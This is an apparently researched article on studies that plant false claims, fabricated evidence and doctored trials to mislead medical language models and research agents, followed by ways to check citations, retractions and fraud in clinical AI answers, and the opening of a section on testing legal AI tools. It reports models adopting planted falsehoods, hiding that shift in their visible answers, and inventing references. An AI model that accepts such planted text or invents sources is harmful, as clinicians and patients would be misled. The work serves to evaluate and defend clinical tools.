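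In the Mount Sinai release, Eyal Klang, a senior researcher, concluded that the wording of a claim influences these models more than its accuracy does. The gap between hospital notes and Reddit doesn't quite establish that, because the claims differed as well as the writing. A model may recognise a popular health myth because people have usually debunked it many times online. The fabricated recommendation was new, and it was one line in an otherwise genuine hospital note.

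The versions with fallacies test style more fairly because the claim itself stayed the same. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that most of the fallacies made the models less likely to accept the claim. The exceptions were appeals to authority and slippery-slope arguments, which predict a chain of worsening consequences. Apart from these two types, a visibly bad argument seems to make a model less likely to accept a claim.

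Larger models tended to accept fewer false claims, with exceptions. According to the commentary reproduced in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, GPT-4o was the least susceptible model and the best at spotting fallacies, and models fine-tuned for medicine did consistently worse than general ones. Medical training is therefore not a sign that a model will resist medical falsehoods. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the ranking is of little use to a buyer now.

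### Who appears to be speaking

Later experiments control more closely what the model reads. MedMisBench, a benchmark introduced in *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), pairs medical exam questions with false claims that support a wrong option. The claim may be unattributed, or attributed to a patient or an authority such as a guideline or discharge note.

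Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, used 8,627 of these questions to compare two kinds of misleading sentence. One was a fabricated clinical claim, and the other asserted that the wrong option was correct without giving a reason. They tested a small DeepSeek model, the open-weight GPT OSS 120B, and the 2026 commercial model GPT-5.4.

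| Model | Chose the wrong option after fabricated evidence | Chose it after a bare assertion | Answer didn't mention the evidence | Answer didn't mention the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

(The last two columns come from a subset of 1,153 questions.)

The bare assertion was more persuasive in every model, which fits poorly with the idea that models fall for whatever looks like science. Its effect depended heavily on who appeared to be speaking. For GPT-5.4, an assertion from an authority raised the share of wrong choices by 71 percentage points, an unattributed one by 53, and one from a patient by only 4. The other two models also discounted patients heavily.

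The visible answers seldom revealed what had happened. When an answer didn't mention the assertion, the model had adopted the wrong option in 61 to 88 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Linzmayer and Elhadad also asked another language model to identify the corrupted decisions. It caught 78 per cent of them, with 5 per cent false alarms, when it had an open model's full reasoning and guidance on what to look for. From the visible answers alone, it never caught more than 32 per cent. The companies behind the leading commercial models don't release the full reasoning, so a hospital that buys one can check only the answers.

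*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates an institution's prestige from the format of the document. The researchers gave 100 tasks, mostly outside medicine, to research agents that work like the deep research modes of ChatGPT and Gemini, and planted documents that supported a false conclusion. None of the reports reached the false conclusion without these documents, but an average of 54.7 per cent endorsed it when a single one was planted.

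With three documents, the study's usual setting, the rate was 61.0 per cent when the documents looked like research papers, 53.0 per cent for blogs, 44.0 per cent for news articles and 37.5 per cent for social media posts. Replacing a prestigious institution with an obscure one lowered the rate less, from 61.0 to 46.2 per cent. Google's Gemini Deep Research, which the team tested separately, was far more sensitive to the institution. Its rate fell from 54 to 8 per cent, so a buyer can't assume that two agents will respond to the same cues in the same way.

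Timing had a larger effect than either cue. When the documents arrived before the research began, 40.5 per cent of reports adopted the false conclusion, and when they arrived just before the final write-up, 85.5 per cent did. An agent that still has searching to do may find something that contradicts the false document, but an agent that has finished searching rarely goes back to check.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a small radiology pilot, found a similar pattern using false findings instead of documents. Agents first committed to a reading of an image, then received a false finding either as the output of a software tool or as prose attributed to someone. The weakest model deferred to both about equally often. The strongest deferred to the tool in 7.7 per cent of cases and to the attributed prose in 76.9 per cent. None of the four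 models had a case in which the agent deferred to the tool but resisted the prose.

The stronger models were therefore better at questioning false evidence attributed to a machine, but not much better when it was attributed to a person. The pilot can't show why, because the format and the named source changed together. The prose may also have looked like an instruction from the user, which a model has other reasons to follow.

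### Trials of heroin and bowling balls

Clinical tools read and summarise trials, which is quite different from answering an exam question that contains a misleading sentence. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to clinical use in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*. They took 203 questions about whether a treatment works, each with the randomised trials that a systematic review had used to answer it. They replaced the treatment's name throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated real treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a dangerous substance such as heroin or mustard gas. They left all other details unchanged, so a trial that had found a benefit for the original drug now appeared to show the same benefit for its replacement.

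The nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to say whether the outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, or answer "uncertain". Without the trials, they chose "uncertain" more often for the replacements than for the real treatments. With the trials, they answered much as they had for the original drug, and none refused. A prompt urging scepticism helped a little, but even then no model's rate of "uncertain" answers was more than 13 percentage points higher for the replacements than for the real treatments. Neither model size nor medical training made a consistent difference.

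Some of the models' written reasoning shows how they accepted absurd details. One calculated results for "the ladder arm" of a trial. Another decided that "SIM card" might mean a flat material, perhaps one that the body absorbs or that takes up little space. A few objected, including one that questioned an article's reliability because nobody would put cocaine in an HIV regimen. For toxic substances, however, up to 80 per cent of the outputs did not indicate that anything was wrong.

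Mo and colleagues also examined the numbers that one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, used to represent the word "toaster" as it read a doctored trial. These numbers at first resembled those for an ordinary object, but after about six mentions of the word they resembled those for a medical treatment. Random sentences from other trials didn't produce this shift. The team tried two remedies on small models. One had another model flag implausible evidence, and the other showed the model its own answer from before it read the trials. Both made the answers slightly more doubtful, but the answers still mostly followed the trials.

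### Better-made evidence

In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied falsehoods that are hard to spot. They had GPT-4.1 write false claims based on real news stories in eight fields, including health. The same model then wrote supporting evidence and revised it until it read like credible journalism. The models being tested rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5.

For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rating was 1.94 with no evidence. A first draft of the evidence made the model slightly more doubtful, lowering the rating to 1.72, but the revised evidence raised it to 3.91. For health claims of the same difficulty, the rating rose less, from 1.67 to 3.21. Qwen-turbo was more credulous with extended reasoning on than off, perhaps because reasoning from false premises only makes the conclusion look better supported.

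Wan and colleagues then asked the models for advice on 800 questions, such as whether to get vaccinated, before and after showing them the evidence. GPT-5 changed its advice in 29 per cent of cases, and Qwen2.5-72B in 37.6 per cent. The paper's introduction describes the 29 per cent as shifts from cautious to riskier advice, but its detailed results section describes such shifts only as frequent among the changes. The questions also covered all eight fields, so the 29 per cent isn't a rate for medical advice.

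Some of the advice might have changed even without the false evidence. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, measured this kind of instability. They revealed case reports to nine models one observation at a time, and after each one the model could wait or commit to one of ten diagnoses. As a control, they compared cases where they repeated an earlier finding with cases where they added irrelevant text. Neither addition gave the model new evidence, yet its next response differed in 5.5 to 34.4 per cent of the comparisons. Without a similar control, nobody can tell how much of the 29 per cent was due to the false evidence.

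The main part of Feng's misleading-evidence experiment avoids this difficulty. For 318 cases, the team wrote a strong and a weak version of a misleading finding, matched in type and format, and inserted each at the same point. The strong version reduced final accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points more than the weak one. Because the versions were matched, this difference comes from the finding's content.

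A good doctor would also change their mind when a finding points strongly to another disease, if the diagnosis is still open. Doing so is harder to defend once earlier findings have ruled out all the alternatives, but strong misleading findings still shifted the models towards the wrong disease at that stage. The shift persisted after the models had seen all the genuine evidence.

### A user who cites sources that don't exist

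Sometimes the false source comes from the user. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials on five open-weight models, using 500 consumer health questions, each paired with a false claim that a physician had checked. The user stated the claim with no source, with one fabricated article, or with fabricated guidelines from a fictitious organisation. In half of the conditions the claim came with the question, and in the other half the user raised it as an objection after the model had answered. For the objections, the team counted only cases in which the model's first answer was correct.

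When the claim came with the question, fabricated sources made the models more likely to accept it. The models accepted it in 1.99 per cent of trials with no source, 2.53 per cent with one article and 3.08 per cent with the guidelines. When the user raised the claim to object to an earlier answer, the models accepted it more often overall, but fabricated sources made them less likely to do so. The rates were 8.69 per cent with no source, 6.63 per cent with one article and 5.67 per cent with the guidelines.

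The models' written reasoning suggests an explanation. The two models whose reasoning the team analysed spent 24.1 per cent of their sentences assessing the user's claim and evidence after an objection with fake sources, compared with 18.2 per cent when the same material came with the question. Once a model has answered, it has only the objection left to examine, and a citation gives it something to criticise. This would also fit Linzmayer and Elhadad's finding that a bare assertion persuades more than fabricated evidence. Qwen2.5-72B, however, gave in more often to an objection with one fake article (12.55 per cent) than to one with no source (7.91 per cent).

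The odds that a model would abandon a correct answer also depended on the user's stated job. They were 2.62 times as high for a physician as for a layperson, 2.19 times for a medical student and 1.23 times for a nurse. The models probably weren't responding to expertise, since a student swayed them much more than a qualified nurse did. When the verified answer was put in the model's instructions, as a retrieval tool might do, the rate of abandoning correct answers after an objection fell only from 7.80 to 6.30 per cent.

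These rates are far lower than those in the other experiments, even for the same model. GPT OSS 120B accepted less than 1 per cent of the false claims here, but chose the wrong option in 43 to 62 per cent of Linzmayer and Elhadad's questions. Those questions were harder and multiple choice, and many of the misleading sentences were attributed to an authority or to no one. GPT OSS also judged the answers in Ping's study, including its own, although its judgements closely matched those of human raters. Ping and colleagues found that the type of question affected the rate more than the model did. The rate was 16.6 per cent for questions about how common a disease is and who is at risk, and 5.5 per cent or less in every other category, so a vendor could greatly change its tool's susceptibility figure by choosing the questions.

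### When following the text is correct

One defence of the models is that they followed their instructions. Retrieval is useless if a model ignores whatever contradicts its training. A trial that overturns standard practice will contradict what a model learned from older sources, and a retraction notice helps only if it overrides what the model learned about the paper.

The defence is strong for some of the results. Mo's questions asked what "these studies" show, and a model that answers "higher" for a made-up drug has read the studies correctly. New drugs have unfamiliar names too, so the name alone doesn't show that the drug is made up. Mo and colleagues decline to say how a model should respond to every false context. In Wan's study, human experts judged 89.5 per cent of the evidence credible, so a careful person with only that text might well have believed it. An unattributed sentence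 saying that option B is correct could look like a hint from the examiner.

It is weaker where the text itself should have raised doubts. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, helps to show where that is:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (chance of such a report if the claim is true ÷ chance of such a report if it is false)

If a trial report is 20 times as likely to appear when its claim is true than when it is false, it raises the probability of a claim from 50 per cent to about 95 per cent, from 1 per cent to about 17 per cent, or from 0.001 per cent to about 0.02 per cent. The same report can therefore justify belief that a new drug works, but almost no belief that a bowling ball does. Mo's models answered in nearly the same way for both, although they had learned what a bowling ball is, and this similarity is better evidence of a fault than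 any single wrong answer.

By the same formula, a professional layout is informative only if false documents are less likely to have one, and a language model can now make any text look like a journal article. An institution's name can be better evidence, because a real guideline from a national body is much more reliable than an anonymous post, but in these experiments the name was only text that anyone could have typed. A tool has good reason to trust a guideline that its software fetched from the issuing body, but much less reason to trust a document that only carries that body's name.

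Zhu's team kept only documents that five models with web search had all classified as misleading when asked to check them, and three of those five were the models that ran the agents. The same model could therefore identify a document as misleading when asked to check it but adopt its conclusion when asked to write a report. Nobody had told the agents to believe what they found, so following instructions is a poor explanation for this behavior. Because the team discarded any document that even one of the five models accepted, the result doesn't show how many false documents these models would catch in general.

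Telling the agents to verify claims made them less likely to adopt the false conclusion, but did not prevent it. In one of the two agent systems, the share of reports that adopted it fell from 60–76 per cent, depending on the model, to 37–57 per cent. A separate check of the finished report brought the share to 20–58 per cent, though the checking agent searched the same contaminated collection. With one model, the two measures together worked less well than either alone.

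Tests of such checkers can also overstate their accuracy. *MedFabric* (2026), a benchmark of small fabricated changes to medical text, criticises earlier tests for giving the checker the exact passage it needs, because a deployed tool has to search for that passage and often finds the wrong one.

Much of the conflict goes away if the tool reports what a document claims separately from whether anyone should rely on it. A summary can state that two trials found a benefit and add that no other source mentions the treatment. Zhu's scoring allows for this because it counted a report as a failure only if the report endorsed the false conclusion. Mo's multiple-choice format is less accommodating, since a model that answered "higher" would get the same label with or without a warning. The team did examine the models' reasoning separately.

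A tool can also be too sceptical. Wan and colleagues put a warning about the author's intentions in front of each piece of evidence, and average belief in the false claims fell by between 8.4 and 40.9 per cent. But the main results cover only false claims, and a warning that made a model doubt everything would produce the same improvement. Their check that a model can recognise deceptive intent has a similar gap, because they asked whether the text supported the claim, which honest evidence also does.

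Linzmayer and Elhadad did include true statements, and their results are the best sign that a model can do more than accept whatever it is told. When the added sentence was true, GPT-5.4 chose the option the sentence favoured more than 88 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for false evidence and 49 per cent for false assertions. The small DeepSeek model chose the favoured option 63 per cent of the time for false evidence and 73 per cent for false assertions, so it distinguished much less well between true and false.

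GPT-5.4 gave almost no weight to what patients said, which looks sensible on an exam question, where a patient's opinion about the answer is worth little. But in a clinic, the patient is often the only source for an allergy, a missed dose or a supplement that appears in no record. A tool that discounted patients as heavily there would reject valid evidence because of who supplied it.

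## Checking the sources behind a clinical answer

How much a model relies on a document depends heavily on the document's wording and apparent author, so someone has to check the sources outside the model, against independent records. The four checks take very different amounts of time. Software can confirm within seconds that a paper exists and that no journal has retracted it. A person needs several minutes to read the paper and see whether it supports the answer, and an examination for undetected fraud can take hours. Doing the checks in that order avoids spending hours on a paper that a lookup would have ruled out.

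Suppose an anaesthetist asks a tool whether granisetron or droperidol better prevents nausea after surgery. The tool picks one and cites a 2006 review that pooled 19 trials. The VITALITY team later re-analysed that review.

### Matching the reference to a record

Most medical papers have two identifiers. PubMed gives each of its records a number, the PMID, and the publisher registers a DOI, usually with Crossref, a non-profit organisation that keeps publishers' reference data. To confirm that a paper exists, the checker fetches the record for the identifier and compares its title, first author, journal and year with those in the tool's reference. If the details don't match, or the reference has no identifier, the checker searches for the title in PubMed and Crossref, then in wider indexes such as Google Scholar.

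An identifier has to lead to the cited article, not just to any article. PMIDs are serial numbers and PubMed holds about 37 million records, so a number made up by a model will usually belong to a real but unrelated article. Shin and colleagues had three general models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) write 270 cardiology reviews with web search switched on, then checked all 8,050 references against PubMed. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026), a summary of their preprint, reports problems in 11.5 per cent of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2 per cent of Claude's and 29.6 per cent of Gemini's. The most common error by far, at 77 per cent of the total, was a valid PMID that belonged to a different article. Only 0.6 per cent of the errors, or roughly 5 to 15 references in the whole set, were pure inventions.

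Invented references used to be much more common. Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, asked three models to find the studies for 11 existing reviews. They counted 28.6 per cent of GPT-4's references as invented, 39.6 per cent of GPT-3.5's and 91.4 per cent of those from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. They used a broad definition, counting a reference as invented if any two of its title, first author and year were wrong. Web search probably explains much of the fall since then, because a model that can search can copy a reference instead of composing one.

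An audit in BMJ Open was carried out between these two, in February 2025, and published in April 2026. Its researchers put 250 questions to Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the average reference was 40 per cent complete and no chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list. This figure measures completeness, not how often references were invented, so it can't be compared directly with the others. The researchers also chose questions likely to provoke misinformation.

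Specialist tools can be much better at citing sources that exist. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 references that OpenEvidence returned for 150 prompts and found no confirmed fabrications.

A tool that cites only real papers can still repeat a claim whose original source is invented, because some real papers contain invented references. Maxim Topaz and colleagues looked for such references in 2.5 million open-access papers from PubMed Central, an archive of full-text articles. beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* (2026), which reproduces part of their letter to The Lancet, reports 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The rate in review articles, which a clinical tool is especially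 likely to retrieve, was 57 per cent higher than in other papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026).

The true number is probably much larger. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in four archives, including a sample from PubMed Central. They measured the share of references whose titles matched nothing, then subtracted what that share had been before language models were widely used. For PubMed Central, the excess reached 0.27 per cent of references by August 2025, or about 8,140 invented references a month, twice as many as Topaz's team found in three years.

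Much of the gap may arise because the Lancet audit checked only references with a PMID. An invented paper has no PMID, so many inventions would have been among the 23 per cent of references that the audit excluded. Topaz's team estimated that 91 per cent of the references it flagged as invented really were, but it did not estimate how many inventions it missed. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, estimated an excess across the whole archive without classifying individual references, so their method cannot identify which ones are fake.

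Readers also cannot rely on recognising an author's name. In Zhao's study, real researchers credited in invented references had on average 68.8 per cent more publications than the authors in comparable genuine references. Peer review caught few of the invented references. The team checked the published versions of 2,241 preprints that had contained unmatched references, and 85.3 per cent of the invented references were still there.

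A strict existence check also rejects some real sources. Topaz's team found one paper listed as "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID", an informal shortening of a real title more than twice as long. Zhao's first automated pass matched 95.1 per cent of references, and many of the rest were websites, reports or titles that the software had misread. A tool that labelled every unmatched reference fake would have flagged nearly one in twenty, mostly wrongly. It is safer to report a full match, a real item with wrong details, or no match found, and to have a person check before calling a reference fabricated.

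Software can do most of this checking. Shin and colleagues tested Chain-of-Verification, a method in which a language model works through a series of checking questions about each reference. In a set of 270 references that experts had already judged, it caught 60 of the 62 faulty ones, including every invented reference and every mismatched PMID. It wrongly flagged about three of the 208 sound ones (a specificity of 98.6 per cent). All of the references concerned cardiology, so the accuracy may differ in other fields.

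*Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, an April 2026 comparison of six medical research systems, reports that a pipeline to verify and repair references raised the best system's citation score from 40.0 to 90.9. But if the software replaces a bad reference with a real paper on the same topic, the answer may not have been based on that paper, and someone still has to confirm that the paper supports the claim.

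The anaesthetist's 2006 review passes the existence check.

### Looking up the status

Crossref acquired the Retraction Watch database in 2023 and made it free to use. Publishers report some retractions to Crossref themselves, while Retraction Watch's staff search for others and enter them by hand, along with the stated reasons. A developer can download the whole database or look up a single DOI through Crossref.

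PubMed keeps its own record of retractions. It labels a withdrawn article "Retracted Publication" and links it to the notice, and it also links articles to corrections and expressions of concern. Because stored copies go out of date, a tool should look up an article's status when it answers or refresh its copy very often. It should check both PubMed and Crossref and act on a notice in either, since one may have a retraction that the other lacks.

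To keep the mark from getting lost as data passes between such systems, NISO recommends that publishers put "RETRACTED" at the start of the article's title and publish the notice as a separate, free document with its own identifier. Publishers should also link the article and the notice in both directions and send the changed record to the services that index the article. The label in the title matters because some tools check only the title, as Tay found with Undermind. But the recommendations are voluntary, and many retractions predate them.

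A clean result shows only that these databases have no notice yet. Retraction often takes years, and some flawed papers never receive a notice. Topaz told ThePrint (2026) that 98.4 per cent of the papers his team flagged for invented references "remain in the literature without correction". Those papers would all pass a status check.

A journal's retraction applies to the journal's version of a paper, not to the preprint, which has its own DOI. A tool that holds only the preprint may look up that DOI, find no notice and treat the study as sound. It needs to follow the link from the preprint to the published article, where Crossref has one, and check both. Some preprints have no published version, so the only possible notice is a withdrawal by the server, which took two years in the bixonimania case.

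When an answer cites a review, the checker also has to look up each trial behind the particular result the answer uses. For a guideline that relies on a review, the checker has to look up the review and then those trials. The anaesthetist's answer fails this check because journals have retracted 16 of the 19 trials in the 2006 review. A pooled estimate is a weighted average of the trials' results, so anyone with the figures can recalculate it without the retracted trials, as the VITALITY team did. The three remaining trials show no significant difference in nausea, so the review no longer supports ranking one treatment above another.

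A tool can do the lookups automatically if its developer has stored which trials each review includes. The recalculation is harder, but the tool can at least warn when journals have retracted most of the trials. A developer with limited time could start with the reviews with few trials, since the VITALITY team found these changed the most.

### Removing retracted papers or showing them

Once a tool identifies a paper as withdrawn, its developer has to either remove the paper or display it with a warning. Removal protects the answer better, because the experiments with planted evidence give little reason to expect a model to discount a persuasive text it has read. But removal can't erase what the model learned in training, and a web search may retrieve the paper again.

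Removing a retracted paper also leaves users without a warning. A doctor who remembers the paper and asks about it may be told that the tool can't find it, and conclude that the collection is incomplete. Some users have good reasons to look for withdrawn work, such as updating a review that relied on it. Others may want to judge a disputed retraction for themselves, as in the mifepristone case.

Showing the paper with a flag avoids these problems but works only if the user sees the flag. Elicit's summary of the retracted tamoxifen study left the flag out.

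A developer can combine the two by keeping retracted papers out of the passages the model writes from and having ordinary software list them beside the answer, with the date, the stated reason and a link to the notice. The model then can't use the papers or leave out the warning. Papers under an expression of concern could stay in the evidence with a similar label, because the journal hasn't yet decided. If a journal has replaced a retracted article with a corrected version, the list should point to the new version. If no sound evidence remains, the tool should tell the user that journals have withdrawn the evidence, because "no evidence found" could suggest that nobody has studied the question.

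With this design, the anaesthetist would get an answer based on the remaining trials, followed by a note that the best-known comparison depended mostly on retracted trials.

### Comparing the paper with the answer

Lotan and colleagues confirmed no invented references in OpenEvidence's answers, but they did not assess whether the references supported the clinical claims. Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison examined what the tool can get wrong about medications. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that it made dosing mistakes for a heart medication, including a dangerously high dose. For a question about managing miscarriage, it summarised research that did not apply. Checking whether the references existed, or what their status was, would not have caught these errors. The school's account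 describes individual errors and gives no error rate.

To catch such errors, the reader opens the full paper and compares it with the answer. The reader checks whether the patients were like this one in age, illness and kidney function, and whether the dose matches in amount, unit, route and frequency, and as a single dose or a daily total. Omitting "per kilogram" from a dose can make it dangerous or useless. The reader then checks what the trial compared the drug with, which outcome it measured, and the direction and size of the result. The reader also checks the dose against the drug's official prescribing information, because a trial may have tested an amount that no regulator approved.

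In the anaesthetist's case, the reader would check the three remaining trials. If they enrolled only adults, they are weak evidence about a child having their tonsils out. If the answer mentions vomiting but the trials measured nausea, the reference doesn't support it. Even if all three trials found no significant difference, that doesn't show the drugs are equally good, because small trials can easily miss a difference.

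Developers would like a model to do this reading, but its accuracy depends heavily on how they supply the paper. *PaperAsk* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash could judge if papers supported given claims. When the models received links through their ordinary web interfaces, with three claims per request, they got at least one claim wrong in 12 to 18 per cent of requests. When they received the full text directly, the failure rate was 1 to 3 per cent.

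A model given a link to a paper may never read the paper itself. When asked for five details, such as the last sentence of the introduction and the number of tables, the models failed on 72 to 91 per cent of papers, and they often returned text from the abstract instead. These rates are high partly because a mistake in any one detail counted as a failure. But relying on the abstract can be a serious problem for a clinical question, because abstracts often leave out the dosing schedule and which patients the trial excluded.

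Asking about many papers at once also hurt accuracy. With ten claims per request, GPT-5 failed 72 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for three. Part of this increase is arithmetic, since one wrong verdict makes the whole request a failure. If errors are independent, the error rate per claim is

e = 1 − (1 − F)^(1/n)

where F is the share of failed requests and n is the number of claims in each. For GPT-5, this gives about 4 per cent per claim with three claims and about 12 per cent with ten, so the model did get worse. An automated support check should therefore take one claim at a time and receive the full text. These were not mainly medical papers, and all three models have successors, so the rates themselves may not carry over to a current clinical tool.

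Wu and colleagues also cite SourceCheckup, an earlier automated test of medical answers, which found that 50 to 90 per cent of answers were not fully supported by their own sources. GPT-4o with web search was among the models that gave such answers. Invented references are now a small part of the problem compared with this incomplete support.

### Looking for fraud that no notice records

The retracted trials in the anaesthetist's question had clean records when the review appeared in 2006, so only a trustworthiness assessment could have helped then. The history of granisetron suggests that one might have. Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist, published many trials of the drug. In 2000, Peter Kranke and colleagues pointed out in a letter to a journal that Fujii's results were implausibly neat, with the same number of headaches in group after group. Little happened until 2012, when John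 Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, analysed 168 of Fujii's trials and showed that the patients' characteristics at the start were distributed in ways that were very unlikely to have arisen by chance. The retractions came only after this analysis, so for twelve years a status check would have found nothing, although a careful reader could have found a published reason for doubt.

Jack Wilkinson of the University of Manchester and colleagues developed INSPECT-SR, a tool for assessing whether randomised trials can be trusted. Reviewers answer about twenty questions in four areas. They look for notices and published criticism of the trial, then examine how it was conducted, including whether the team registered it in advance, had ethical approval and could plausibly have recruited that many patients in the time. They also check for copied text or images, and for impossible or contradictory results,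 such as percentages that no whole number of patients could produce. They grade their concern in each area and then overall.

It is a structured judgment and cannot prove fraud. An honest team may have registered its trial late or made a typing error in a table, while a skilled forger can avoid most of the signs. It also takes time and some statistical training, so nobody can apply it to every paper behind every answer. A hospital could reserve it for the few trials that a treatment decision depends on, or rely on reviews whose authors have already applied it.

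Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews, has had a policy on problematic studies since 2021. It calls a study problematic if there are serious questions about whether its data or findings can be trusted, whether or not a journal has retracted it. Cochrane's reviewers leave retracted studies out of their analyses. If they have serious doubts about a study that hasn't been retracted, they ask its authors for an explanation and can list it as "awaiting classification", outside the analysis, until they resolve the matter. A clinical tool could use the same "awaiting classification" category to avoid relying on a trial without accusing anyone of fraud.

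Automated detection is much faster but uses far less information. Chen and colleagues' Pub-Guard-LLM reads only a paper's title, abstract and authorship details, plus reputation ratings for the authors, institutions and journal, so it can't check the tables for impossible numbers. Depending on the mode, it assesses the paper alone, assesses it alongside related articles from PubMed, or decides after one model has argued for the paper and another against it.

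Chen and colleagues report each mode's recall (r), the share of retracted articles it catches, and its F1 score (F), which combines recall with precision, the share of its accusations that are correct. Precision follows from the other two:

precision = F × r / (2r − F)

In the general test set, 22.4 per cent of the articles were retracted. From that proportion and each mode's precision, one can estimate how often the mode flagged a valid paper. One can then estimate how it would perform if only 2 per cent of papers were fraudulent, the upper estimate for paper-mill output in 2022.

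| Mode | Retracted articles caught | Valid articles wrongly flagged | Flags that would be correct if 2% of papers were fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 85% | about 16% | about 10% |
| With related articles | 67% | about 7% | about 16% |
| Debate | 91% | about 20% | about 9% |

In a collection of 10,000 papers with 200 frauds, the debate mode would catch about 181 of the frauds and flag more than 1,900 valid papers. A tool that dropped every flagged paper would lose a fifth of its sound evidence, perhaps including the only good trial of a rare disease. A larger share of the flags would be correct if fraud were more common. Chen and colleagues cite another estimate, from Sabel and colleagues, that over a fifth of new medical articles are at least partly fraudulent. At that rate, more than half of the flags would be correct in every mode, but this better result depends on fraud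 being widespread across whole fields.

The labels add some uncertainty because Chen and colleagues counted an article as fraudulent if PubMed marked it as retracted. Journals also retract articles for honest error, and some of the articles counted as valid may be undetected frauds. The system was also less accurate on papers by highly rated authors and institutions. Because it uses reputation as evidence, it may well make more false accusations against unknown authors at obscure hospitals, though the published scores don't show whether it does. A flag from such a system justifies reading the paper closely but is a poor reason to delete it.

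### What vendors state about their own checks

OpenEvidence's public claims mostly concern the quality of its sources. According to the 2026 review *OpenEvidence*, its founder, Daniel Nadler, has said that the company trained its model only on material it could legally use, at first from US government bodies and later under licences from publishers. Pharmacy Times (2026) lists the JAMA Network, the New England Journal of Medicine and Cochrane among its partners. Such agreements can give a tool genuine, complete texts, which helps it cite sources that exist and support its answers. They don't show that the tool checks for retractions, which it still needs to do because leading journals retract papers too. In the tests by Labenbacher and colleagues, OpenEvidence was poor at identifying retracted articles.

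The product also labels some sources "New Research" or "Leading Journal", according to a 2025 article, *OpenEvidence: Enhancing Medical Student Clinical Rotations With AI but With Limitations*. The article counts these labels as an advantage because they may increase users' confidence. This benefit is doubtful, because a paper can deserve both labels and still be fraudulent, and a new paper has had the least time to attract criticism. Another 2026 article, *OpenEvidence*, describes a more useful feature, an email alert that tells users when the answer to an earlier question has changed. A buyer should ask whether a retraction triggers this alert, since it would then reach a doctor who had relied on the paper months before.

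Clinicians who try the tool often like its answers. In *Promise or Precaution*, a small study from October 2026, 11 clinicians in six countries searched ten common conditions and rated about 88 per cent of the answers completely or almost entirely accurate. Argument and evidence scored lower, at 75 per cent. The raters were the study's own authors, and such tools probably do best on common conditions.

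These results may already be out of date. On 8 September 2026, the day the Wisconsin school publicised its study, OpenEvidence announced three new models for clinicians (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). The perfect score in that title went to another OpenEvidence model, Darwin, on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. An exam score measures whether a model picks the right answer, not whether its references are sound.

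Doximity, a rival company, advertises its own dose verification tool. Hughes (2026), in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*, reports that the tool outperformed general AI models in research released by Doximity itself. The tool addresses the kind of error Bergsbaken's team found, but a hospital should want an independent test before relying on it. Consensus has been more specific about retractions. It names publishers and Retraction Watch among its data sources, and outsiders can test that claim by asking it about papers on Retraction Watch's list.

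## Testing legal research tools for invented, overruled and misdescribed cases

The companies behind Lexis and Westlaw own the leading citators and now sell AI research tools. Outsiders can see only the tools' output, so researchers have tested them by asking legal questions and grading the answers. The best-known results are single error rates that combine citing invented cases, relying on overruled ones, misdescribing real ones and accepting false premises. These errors have different causes, and a tool that rarely makes one may still make the others often.

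### General chatbots without a legal database

*Large Legal Fictions* (2024), an early study by Matthew Dahl and colleagues, found that general chatbots gave false information (hallucinated) on between 58 and 82 per cent of legal questions on average. Not all of these errors were invented cases. One task used 279 Supreme Court decisions that the Court had explicitly overruled and asked for the year each was overruled. Only the exact year counted as correct, so a model could fail even if it could identify the case as overruled. The study tested the models' recall, and developers have long since replaced those models.

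Legal publishers presented retrieval as the solution to hallucinations. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

### The Stanford test of commercial tools

Magesh, Surani and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). In spring 2024 they evaluated Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The first two search court decisions and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides and similar material prepared by the company's lawyers. For comparison, the team also tested GPT-4 Turbo with no documents to search.

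The team publicly registered its 202 questions before running them, so that nobody could choose questions based on the tools' results. Eighty were general research questions, including 20 from a bar exam course. Another 70 had answers that depended on place or time, such as questions about recent changes in the law or disagreements between federal appeals courts. Twenty-two contained a false premise, and 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

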